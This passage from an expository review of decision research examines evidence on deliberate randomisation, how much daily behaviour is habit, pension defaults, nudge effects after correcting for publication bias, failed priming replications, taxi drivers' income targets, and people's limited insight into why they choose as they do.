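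Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the idea more directly. After students had answered each question four times, the researchers let them choose a mixture openly by picking an urn of four balls, with any number from zero to four assigned to one gamble and the rest to the other. Students chose a mixture in 25% of cases. If they had been trying to produce the same mixture earlier, a student who picked an urn with three balls for a gamble should have chosen that gamble in three of the four earlier answers. The numbers matched in only 15% of the cases where students chose a mixture.

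The students had not known that the questions would be repeated, so their earlier choices could not be expected to match their chosen mixtures exactly. If they had tossed a suitably weighted mental coin each time, chance would often have produced a mismatch, but about 40% of cases should still have matched. In 61% of the cases where students explicitly chose a mixture, they had earlier picked the same gamble all four times, compared with about 25% expected from the mental coin. Deliberate mixing therefore explains these earlier choices poorly.

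People also seldom mix when it costs them anything. In another of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiments, participants took a costly coin toss only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never took one. *Motivating Mixtures* attributes most of the mixtures people openly choose to noisy choice, and only a few to a real taste for mixing.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, defend deliberate mixing. They gave 109 students in Rome a new set of gambles and found switching rates of 34% for easy questions and 38% for hard ones when the repeats were spaced out, and 20% and 27% when the repeats came in a row. Students switched more when one gamble had the better chance of the top prize but was worse in other respects, which Manghi and colleagues interpret as occasionally trying for the big win.

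They also report that switching had little to do with difficulty or closeness. But one of their "easy" questions offered two gambles with identical average payoffs, so the label was less meaningful than in the earlier experiments. When they controlled for conflicts between the gambles' features, people switched less when the average payoffs were further apart.

Some evidence of mixing comes from outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a study by Dwenger and colleagues of German university applicants, who had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one would count. A significant fraction submitted conflicting rankings, even when they had no strategic reason to.

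### Adding an option

Another test is to add an option to the menu. Under ordinary random utility, this can never make an existing option more popular, a property called regularity. A woman who picks the apple from all three fruits must have scored it above the pear at that moment, so she would also have picked it if the plum had been missing. With the logit numbers above, she chooses the apple over the pear 73% of the time, and adding the plum reduces the apple's share to 67%.

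Deliberate mixing can break this rule. Suppose the cautious person can choose between gamble x, worth $10 to her on one view and $2 on the other, and gamble y, worth $5 on both. She always takes y. If someone then adds gamble z, worth $2 on the first view and $10 on the second, she can mix x and z evenly and get roughly $6 on both. She now chooses x half the time, though she never chose it before z was added. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing necessarily leads to violations of regularity.

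A violation of regularity rules out ordinary random utility, with any utilities and any distribution of noise, but it does not prove that anyone randomised deliberately. The café customer who began ordering soup after curry joined the menu also violated regularity, because the curry made the daily board worth reading. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by showing people the information directly and checking whether the effect disappears. The repeated-choice experiments above mostly offered two gambles at a time, so they provide little evidence about regularity.

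### Causes nobody recorded

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a man who avoids his favourite restaurant whenever he sees a former partner going in. This rule makes his choices perfectly predictable, but a researcher who doesn't know about the former partner would call them noisy.

To look for such hidden causes, Wang and Wilson had people choose between two slot machines after seeing a few payouts from each. Several minutes later, they repeated the game with exactly the same payouts, without telling the participants. An overlooked feature of the payouts would drive the same choice both times, whereas fresh noise would make the second choice independent of the first. Someone who picks the worse-looking machine 27% of the time because of fresh noise should give different answers in 2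 × 0.27 × 0.73, or 39%, of repeated games.

The 65 participants in the main analysis were more consistent than chance, but far from perfectly consistent. Wang and Wilson estimated that what people saw in the game accounted for about 14% of the variability, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. The remaining 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it also includes the effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where people were looking or what they remembered from other games. Simulations also suggested that the method underestimates the effect of what people saw.

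Participants chose the worse-looking machine more often with six turns left than with one. With six turns, they could use what they learned from it later. Some variability may therefore help people reach their goals, even when they do not plan it and could not truthfully give that benefit as their reason.

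## How much of daily behaviour is habit?

Habit can make people repeat a choice after the reason for it has gone, though their choices can also vary by chance when nothing has changed.

### How a habit forms

People form habits by repeating a rewarding action in a stable setting. When the commuter first buys coffee at the station, she wants coffee and looks for somewhere to get it. Each rewarding purchase strengthens her association between the kiosk and buying, until seeing the kiosk is enough to prompt the purchase. This happens gradually, so no particular morning marks the start of the habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Burgler and colleagues (2026) found that habits were stronger when people performed the action often, in a stable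 setting, and felt pleased, and weaker when they found it difficult.

Habit can start an action, carry it through, or both, so a single action can be partly habitual and partly deliberate. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, use the example of a shower. One person decides to take a shower and then washes without thinking about the order of the steps. Another gets into the shower automatically on waking but pays attention while washing.

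### Taking away the reward

Repetition does not prove that an action is a habit, because a person may repeat a choice that is still the best one. The standard test is to make the outcome less valuable and see whether the action continues. Psychologists first did this with rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. They either let the rats eat pellets until full or made them ill after eating some, then returned them to the lever. The lever no longer delivered food, so the rats could not learn to stop by receiving pellets they no longer wanted. Moderately trained rats pressed less than before, but extensively trained rats kept pressing.

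In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) ran a similar test with popcorn. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a free box that was either an hour old or a week old, and weighed the boxes after 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fresh popcorn about 3.6 and the stale about 2.7, and those with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as the others did.

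| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Drop in share of box eaten when stale: cinema | Drop in share of box eaten when stale: meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Moderate | 20 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| Strong | 10 percentage points | 23 percentage points |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box. The 10-point difference between fresh and stale popcorn could have been due to chance, though that does not prove there was no difference. The better evidence for habit is that people with strong habits clearly ate less stale popcorn than fresh in the meeting room, where nothing reminded them of the cinema.

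In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema with one hand and held the box with the other. When people with strong habits used their usual hand, they again ate similar amounts of fresh and stale popcorn. When they had to use the other hand, they ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, although this difference was only borderline significant.

Both experiments were small, and the key results only just reached statistical significance. The experiments compared people with existing habits, so frequent popcorn eaters may have differed from the rest in other ways. People also reported their habits after eating, so the amount they had just eaten could have influenced their answers.

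### 43% or 65%?

The most quoted estimate of how much daily behaviour is habit comes from Wood, Quinn and Kashy's *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002). They gave students in Texas watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. An activity counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. In the first study, 70 students recorded one activity per chime for a day, and 35% of the activities were habits. In the second, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days, and 43% were habits.

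This definition measures repetition, not what caused the action, so a student who works at the same desk every day meets it even if she seriously considers going out each time. In their second study, Wood and colleagues found that students were thinking about something else during 51% of their habits, compared with 36% of their other activities. If the definition also required students to be thinking about something else, the 43% would fall to about 22%.

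Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, measured habit by how automatic an action felt rather than how often people did it. They prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing at that moment. Of the activities reported, 65% were started by habit, 88% were carried out habitually, and 76% were in line with people's intentions. Exercise was more likely than other activities to be started by habit, but less likely to be carried out habitually.

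*Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the questions, apparently from the same survey. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had made the decision to act "automatically" and "without thinking". The average rating was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so the percentage of actions counted as habits depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about 57% would be above 4 and 36% above 5.

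The two definitions also classify some actions differently. Someone who automatically checks her phone wherever it buzzes has a habit by the second definition but not by the first, because the place keeps changing. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* proposes a third definition, based on how regularly people do something when they have the opportunity. By this standard, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as always switching off the light when leaving a room. The rise from 43% to 65% therefore does not show that people have become more habitual, or that the earlier study missed a third of their habits.

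Both studies also sampled moments, so longer activities were more likely to be in progress when the chime or prompt came. Watching a two-hour film is much more likely to appear in the results than flicking a light switch. The percentages are therefore better estimates of how likely people are to be doing something habitual at a typical moment than of the share of all actions that are habits.

People can report that they don't remember deciding to do something, but they cannot observe the learned link that is supposed to have triggered it. Their answers could overstate habit, since a quick decision may leave no memory and someone prompted an hour into a task may have forgotten how it began. They could also understate it, since people tend to attribute habitual actions to their moods, according to *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*.

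### Habitual and intended

The University of Surrey's press release on the 2025 survey, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46% of activities were both started by habit and in line with people's intentions. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
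| Started by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

About seven in ten of the activities that habit started were in line with people's intentions, so the headline's contrast between autopilot and choice is misleading. But habit does make a mismatch more likely, since 29% of the activities it started were not in line with intentions, compared with 14% of the others. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) reports that about a sixth of all activities were habitual from start to finish and did not match people's goals.

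Even these activities were not necessarily irrational. Respondents rated how well an activity fitted an existing plan or goal, so someone gazing out of a window might give a low rating without having planned to do anything else. The 76% may also be too high, because some people may have decided only when asked that they had meant to do what they were doing.

Habits can meet the standards of consistency and success, and they save people the effort of comparing options again every day. People sometimes use habits deliberately for this reason. Gardner and colleagues describe someone who doesn't feel like exercising but goes to the gym because being there will prompt her to start.

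The causal sense of "rational" is harder to satisfy. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, point out that fastening a seatbelt can serve a driver's goal of staying safe even when that goal doesn't prompt her to do it. Her concern for safety may explain how she acquired the habit but not why she reached for the belt today. The 46% figure therefore measures how often people's habits match their intentions, but not how often those intentions caused the action.

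### Do habits depend on goals?

A professor walks towards an entrance to his office building although he knows the entrance is closed for repairs. Wood, Mazar and Neal argue that the familiar route triggered his walk without involving any current goal. When he reaches the barrier, he starts to act on his goal of getting to his office and looks for another door.

*Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (Kruglanski and Szumowska, 2020) argues that habits also serve goals. On their view, the professor's old goal of using that entrance was still active and temporarily prevailed over his new one. They point to evidence that people adjust habitual behaviour when its rewards change. People may adjust habits more slowly than other behaviour, but Kruglanski and Szumowska attribute this to people paying less attention to the consequences of habits.

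Some of the best evidence for separate systems comes from brain damage. Parkinson's disease impairs people's ability to learn some tasks by habit but not their ability to learn the same tasks in a flexible, goal-directed way. Damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for forming conscious memories, has the opposite effect. Wood, Mazar and Neal also describe an experiment in which hungry people repeatedly practised choosing carrots, and continued to choose them when they could have had M&Ms. Their implicit attitudes to the two foods, which the experimenters measured indirectly, did not explain why they kept choosing carrots.

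These results show that people can learn in two ways, but they do not rule out a goal behind every habitual act. Someone who chooses carrots over M&Ms may want to be healthy, to please the experimenter or to finish quickly. Wood, Mazar and Neal object that nobody could rule out every such goal, so the claim that all habits serve goals cannot be tested in practice.

Habit theorists can also explain away contrary evidence. If a person stops doing something once its reward has lost its value, they can say she had a habit but deliberately overrode it. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to Wood, Mazar and Neal, argues that they dismiss goal-directed explanations too easily. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people in one supposed test of habit knew enough about the outcomes to have acted on that knowledge instead of habit.

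The popcorn experiments show how researchers can narrow down the possible goals. If people ate stale popcorn just to have something to do, they should also have eaten it in the meeting room. They might instead have wanted the full cinema experience, and people with strong habits tended to describe eating popcorn that way. But they could have had that experience with either hand. A goal theorist could explain the second experiment by adding that eating with the wrong hand was awkward and that only fresh popcorn was worth the trouble. If so, people with strong habits should also leave stale popcorn uneaten when the box is hard to open.

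### Trouble in the laboratory

De Wit and colleagues tried to create habits through repeated practice in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In one, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn. One group practised for a day and pressed about 2,100 times on average, while the other practised for three days and averaged about 11,400. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one of the snacks. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack by similar amounts, although the group with more practice should have been more likely to continue if repetition builds habits.

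An earlier experiment with 31 people, published by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had found the expected effect of practice. Several attempts to reproduce this result have failed. In two of them, most people kept pressing for the unwanted snack whether they had practised for one day or three, and the researchers suggested that one day was enough to form a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, those who had practised for three days were no more likely to keep pressing than those who had practised for one, and most students in both groups adjusted. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood which reward had changed.

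Another test reverses the effect of the action, so that pressing the key prevents a reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test also fails to detect habits formed through extended practice.

Three days may be too little practice, since everyday habits take 66 days on average to form. People in experiments also pay attention to the task, which helps them override a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people responded out of habit when they had to answer quickly and according to their goals when they had more time. Someone watching trailers in a dark cinema may be more like the person who has to answer quickly. The laboratory results are therefore compatible with strong everyday habits, but they also suggest that people can often override a habit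 when they notice that the outcome has changed.

### Breaking a habit

Studies of everyday behaviour also find that intentions still matter. *Do habits always override intentions?* found that people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks and that people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer. It found no sign that intentions mattered less for people with stronger habits.

In *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026) tested ways to weaken unhealthy snacking habits in a 13-week trial with 313 people. Each participant identified a situation that prompted unhealthy snacking at home. Some then planned to do something else in that situation, some planned to resist the urge, and others planned to keep snacks out of reach. Half of each of these groups also received rewards. A control group made no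 plan.

Average habit strength fell from 2.63 to 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it fell in the control group too. Adjusted for starting scores, final habit strength was 1.49 among people with a plan and 1.72 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the researchers' 12 predictions was supported. Habits weakened faster at first among people with a plan, but only in the first week.

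The trial did not compare the strategies cleanly, because 35% of people's plans did not match the strategy they were supposed to use. The general decline is also hard to interpret. Everyone who joined wanted to snack less, and recording a habit every day may itself help weaken it. People also needed a score above the middle of the scale to join, so some people's scores may have been unusually high at that point and would have fallen anyway.

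### What habit does to forecasts

Maximising models usually predict that people will respond when a price changes. If people buy from habit, some will respond late or not at all. Suppose that 100 commuters buy coffee every day, the price rises, and a maximising model correctly calculates that 40 would now be better off without it. If all 40 reconsider each morning, they stop at once. If instead 24 of the 40 buy from habit, and each week one in ten of those 24 still buying notices the new price and stops, then 16 people stop immediately, 32 have stopped after ten weeks and 38 after six months.

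In this case, the model correctly predicts the final level of sales but not sales in the first few weeks. An economist who inferred the commuters' preferences from those weeks would conclude that they cared less about the price than they do. If the habitual buyers never reconsider, sales fall by only 16 and the model's prediction remains wrong.

The two theories of habit make different predictions. Kruglanski and Szumowska's theory suggests that people will adjust once they notice the coffee is no longer worth the price. Wood, Mazar and Neal's gives more weight to the setting. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* similarly argues that changing people's intentions has little effect on the habit itself, and recommends disrupting the cues that trigger it. On this view, moving the kiosk to an equally convenient spot could change what people buy even at the same price. A maximising model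 based only on price and convenience would predict no change.

Some evidence suggests that habits depend on their setting. In studies that Neal and colleagues review, people with strong habits kept to them while they lived in the same place, and their goals had little influence. Moving house seemed to free them to act on their goals. Ji and Wood (2007) followed students' purchases, including fast food, and found that students with strong buying habits tended to repeat them in familiar settings, whatever they intended.

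None of these findings directly measures how people respond to prices. The popcorn was free, and the experiments measured only how much people ate after accepting it. Inertia in pension saving also delays people's responses to incentives, but a worker who leaves her contributions unchanged may not be acting on a habit. A forecaster also can't assume that 65% of buyers will ignore a price rise, because that figure covers everything from work to housework and measures how people's actions began, not how often they reconsider them. To predict coffee sales, she would need to know how many commuters buy without deciding to and how soon they notice what they are paying.

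## Which findings hold up outside the laboratory?

Pension saving is a better test of inertia than coffee, because employers record what people pay in and sometimes change the rules only for new staff.

### Defaults

A default is what happens to a person who makes no choice. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed the default in its 401(k), a pension plan into which employees pay part of their wages. Before the change, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and paid 3% of their wages into a low-risk fund. Of the employees hired in the year before the change, 49% had joined, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after, although the earlier group had more time to join. Many of the new members also kept the 3% rate and the low-risk fund, a combination that few earlier employees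 had chosen.

Both groups had the same options, so a maximising model that scores only the options cannot explain a gap of 37 points. But people who join a plan do not necessarily end up with more savings. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

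The policies seemed to raise saving by 2.6% of income when the estimate covered only the first year and assumed, as earlier researchers had, that 85% of people accept the yearly increases. The full estimate was 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Part of the difference arises because employees who were not enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Only 40% of the employees still at their firm accepted the first automatic increase. Many people also left before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, as Choi, Laibson and colleagues acknowledge. But in the records of one large plan administrator, with more than two million members, 40% of departing workers cashed out everything.

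Defaults therefore strongly affect what people do at first but have much less effect on what they end up with. More than one model of how people save can explain these effects. The economist Taha Choukhmane built a model of workers who plan ahead but bear a cost of $250 whenever they change their contributions. In this model, workers who are automatically enrolled stay in, and those who are not wait to join until their employer's contributions make it more worthwhile. The objection to assumed thinking costs applies here too, since few people would say that filling in a form is as bad as losing $250. In a rival model, people give too much weight to the present, so they put off opting out and then spend the money when they change jobs.

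### Nudges and missing trials

Defaults, reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours are all nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open and hardly alter the financial incentives. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates of the effects of nudges from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which would put a typical nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who had not been nudged.

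An average of published results can be far too high even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who claim a benefit by 2 percentage points, and 80 teams test it in small trials. By chance, 10 teams find a fall of 6 points, 60 find a rise of 2, and 10 find a rise of 10. The average across all 80 trials is 2, the true effect. In trials this small, only the rise of 10 is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If only the trials with significant results are published, the published average is 10.

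If the teams publish every significant result and one in ten of the others, readers see ten trials with a rise of 10 points, six with a rise of 2 and one with a fall of 6. The published average is 6.2 points, about three times the real effect of 2. With 64 times as many people in each trial, nearly all the results would fall between 1 and 3 points and nearly all would be significant, so the teams would publish almost everything and the average would be close to 2.

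The figure of one in ten is DellaVigna and Linos's estimate, in *RCTs to Scale* (2020), of how often academics publish nudge trials without significant results. They could compare the published trials with a complete record because two American "nudge units", which test nudges for federal and local government, gave them the results of every trial the units had run.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
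|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Correcting the academic average of 8.7 points for unpublished trials reduced it to 3.2. In the published version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and the government units' average of 1.4 points to selective publication. Most of the rest reflects differences in the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

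With an increase of 1.4 points, about 186 people in a thousand act instead of 172. That can be good value for a government, because changing a letter costs almost nothing, but this kind of nudge doesn't change what most people do. The comparison left out defaults, which tend to have larger effects. When the researchers asked people beforehand to guess the nudge units' average, the median guess was 4 points, though people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95.

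### Is the average nudge worthless?

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied several statistical corrections to Mertens's data and gave more weight to the corrections that fitted the data better. They did this once with every estimate and once with only the most precise estimate from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise estimates |
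|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found that the data for all nudges together were about equally likely whether the true average effect was zero or not, although their title is easy to misread as saying that nudges do not work. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges, where the data were 34 times more likely if the average was zero, but undecided for structure nudges. Effects also differed between studies, so some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues reached an average of 0.01 by another method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), and also stressed how much the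 effects vary.

Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which may be wrong. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in Mertens's data are positive, with many small ones and a few large ones. A curve centred near zero fits the positive estimates reasonably well but implies almost as many negative ones, which the models then treat as unpublished. Perhaps most nudges instead have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones, in which case far fewer results are missing. The published data cannot distinguish these possibilities. DellaVigna and Linos had also found the bell curve too restrictive for their academic trials.

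Replication Index also calculates that, even in Maier's model, the nudges with positive effects have an average effect of 0.26. But the true effects in that model have a spread of about 0.3, and the positive half of any bell curve with that spread averages about 0.24, even if the curve is centred on zero. A government that cannot tell in advance which nudges will work gets the overall average, not the average of the successes. The more useful estimate is that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

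Some of the spread in effect sizes comes from how they are calculated. The largest effect in the data, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the dish had eaten the same amount, so there was little variation between customers, and dividing by that small variation produced a very large effect size. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The main objection in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on the Data Colada blog, is that averaging bigger portions with reminder letters doesn't show what either does.

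The choice of correction also matters in newer work. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of the effect of information, appeals and nudges on green behaviour. Correcting for bias reduced the average effect from 0.09 to zero. Almost all of that reduction came from a method that treats larger effects in smaller trials as a sign of bias. Without this method and a closely related one, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. For recycling, the corrected effect was 0.02 with these methods and 0.44 without them.

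Small trials may exaggerate effects, but they may also be small because researchers visited people at home, which could work better than sending a letter. Only large trials of the same intervention can settle which explanation is right. According to Hardaker and colleagues, a trial needs about 40,000 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the 0.028 found in the larger studies.

The widest survey so far, by Tim Kaiser and colleagues, covers 269 meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour in health, finance and sustainability, including some that used incentives. New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025) reports that they found an average effect of 0.17, or 0.06 after correction, with large differences they could not explain. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* puts the corrected average for trials to reduce meat consumption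 at only 0.01. Some modest effects do last. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that the effect of sending households reports on their energy use fades by only 10% to 20% a year after the reports stop.

### Behavioural priming

In 1996 the psychologists John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that a few words could change how fast people walk. This would be surprising if a letter designed to persuade people changes what 14 in a thousand do. They asked 30 students to make sentences from jumbled words, and for half the students the words included some associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Those students then took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, compared with 7.3 seconds for the others, but did not think the words had affected them.

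In behavioural priming, a cue triggers behaviour without the person noticing its influence. In 1998 Ad Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had spent a few minutes thinking about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a general knowledge test than people who had thought about football hooligans. The following year, John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand argued that most of everyday life is determined by processes like this, which our surroundings trigger without our awareness.

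The experiments did not hold up. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with 120 people and timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words did not affect how fast people walked. In a second experiment, people walked more slowly only when the experimenters had been led to expect it, so the experimenters may have influenced them. In 2018, 23 laboratories repeated the professor experiment with 4,493 people and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points. Daniel Kahneman, who had told readers of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they had to accept such findings, later wrote that he had relied too much on small studies.

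Other kinds of priming are well established. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", but that doesn't show that priming changes how they act. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues did find an average effect size of about 0.35 on behaviour across 352 estimates, with larger effects when the words related to a goal the person valued. Most of the studies were small, and selective publication distorts results most when studies are small. If the result is right, though, the words work more like a reminder of something the person already wants than a hidden command.

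Without these experiments, there is little good evidence that a trivial cue can make people do something they have neither practised nor chosen. The evidence about habits does not depend on these experiments. In the popcorn experiments, the cinema was a cue, but it worked on people who had eaten popcorn there many times. The failed replications also do not show that people know why they act, because people can be wrong about large and obvious influences too.

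### Taxi drivers

New York taxi drivers can decide each day when to stop work, so a driver who wants the most money for his time should work longer on busy days. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler analysed drivers' trip sheets and concluded that many do the opposite. They suggested that a driver sets himself a loose income target for the day and goes home when he reaches it.

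Suppose a driver stops work each day when he reaches a target of $200. He works ten hours on a slow day at $20 an hour and eight on a busy day at $25, earning $400 for 18 hours. For the same 18 hours, he would earn $405 if he worked nine hours each day, or $410 if he worked eight on the slow day and ten on the busy one.

Economists measure this behaviour by the elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours worked for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. A strict income target implies an elasticity of −1, since hours must fall by about 1% for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. Camerer and colleagues found clearly negative elasticities in two of their three samples, and an average of about −1 among inexperienced drivers.

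Errors in the records can create the same pattern. If a driver earns $200 in ten hours but his sheet shows eight, he appears to have earned $25 an hour and gone home early. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using what other drivers earned on the same day. Henry Farber raised another difficulty in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*. One good day barely changes a driver's lifetime income, so a driver who plans ahead should decide when to stop mainly by how long he has worked, not by how much he has earned. Drivers who have worked longer have usually also earned more, so a driver who stops because he is tired can appear to be stopping because he has reached an earnings target.

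Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, revisited the question using electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Most drivers worked longer when pay was better, and few cut their hours sharply. New drivers who responded less to good days were more likely to quit, while those who stayed quickly learned to work longer on those days. This may help explain why the earlier study found the strongest signs of income targets among inexperienced drivers.

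Farber also separated changes in earnings that drivers could predict from those that surprised them. If a driver's target is whatever he expects to earn that day, only surprises can push him above or below it, and surprises made up about an eighth of the variation. Targets also could not explain the shortage of taxis in the rain, because drivers earned no more per hour when it rained and so were not reaching a target early. The published version, *Why you can't find a taxi in the rain* (2015), concludes that income targets are not an important factor in how long drivers work each day.

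Other economists have since found signs of a target in similar records. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but that money earned late in the shift had a much stronger effect than money earned early. They suggested that a driver's target rises during the day as he gets used to a good morning. An unexpected $20 might then lead him to stop if he earned it at the end of a shift, but not at the start. This is hard to explain with a maximising model, since the money is worth the same whenever he earns it. Still, a shifting target affects total hours less than the fixed one proposed in 1997, and drivers who have one could still work longer on days they know will be good.

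### Which classic effects replicate

In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 experiments from leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the average effect was half as large. A similar project in experimental economics in 2016 reproduced 11 of 18 results, with effects about two thirds as large as the originals.

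Several of the best-known findings about judgement and choice have replicated well. In 2014 the Many Labs project tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, and the two that clearly failed were both priming effects. The framing effect in the disease problem replicated at about half its original size.

Anchoring was stronger than in the original study. People gave higher estimates of quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was too high than after seeing one that was too low. This is consistent with the weak results for random prices, because a person who has no idea how high a mountain is may take the number in the question as a hint.

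Prospect theory's original choice problems have held up too. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave them to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, though often with smaller effects. Evidence also supports the house-money effect, in which people take more risks with money they have just won. *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* estimates that such windfalls make people about 1.3 times as likely to gamble or spend, and finds little sign of publication bias.

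A high replication rate shows that a pattern is real, but not what causes it. If many participants misread a question or answer carelessly, an exact repeat will reproduce their errors. The Many Labs effects were generally about as large online as in laboratories, so the results do not depend much on where people answer. But the questions were the same in both settings, and people outside experiments seldom choose between gambles whose odds they know.

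## Do people know why they chose as they did?

An experimenter can find out whether a detail affects people's choices by changing it for only some of them. If the groups then choose differently, the detail had an effect, whether or not anyone noticed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared the results of such experiments with the explanations participants gave. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

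Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour much as they would a stranger's, by looking for a plausible cause. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies had not been there. His answer may well be true, but only because a common theory about why people enjoy parties happens to fit his case.

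### Stockings and detergents

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should have been more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

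These explanations are harder to fault than they seem. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after learning the word pair and 10 would have said it anyway, the pair made no difference to half of those 20. The other 10 probably also had to know the brand for the pair to affect their answer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more than the pair.

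When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number affected. For some answers, no students said the pair had influenced them, while for another, the number who said it had was about 2.4 times the number it had influenced.

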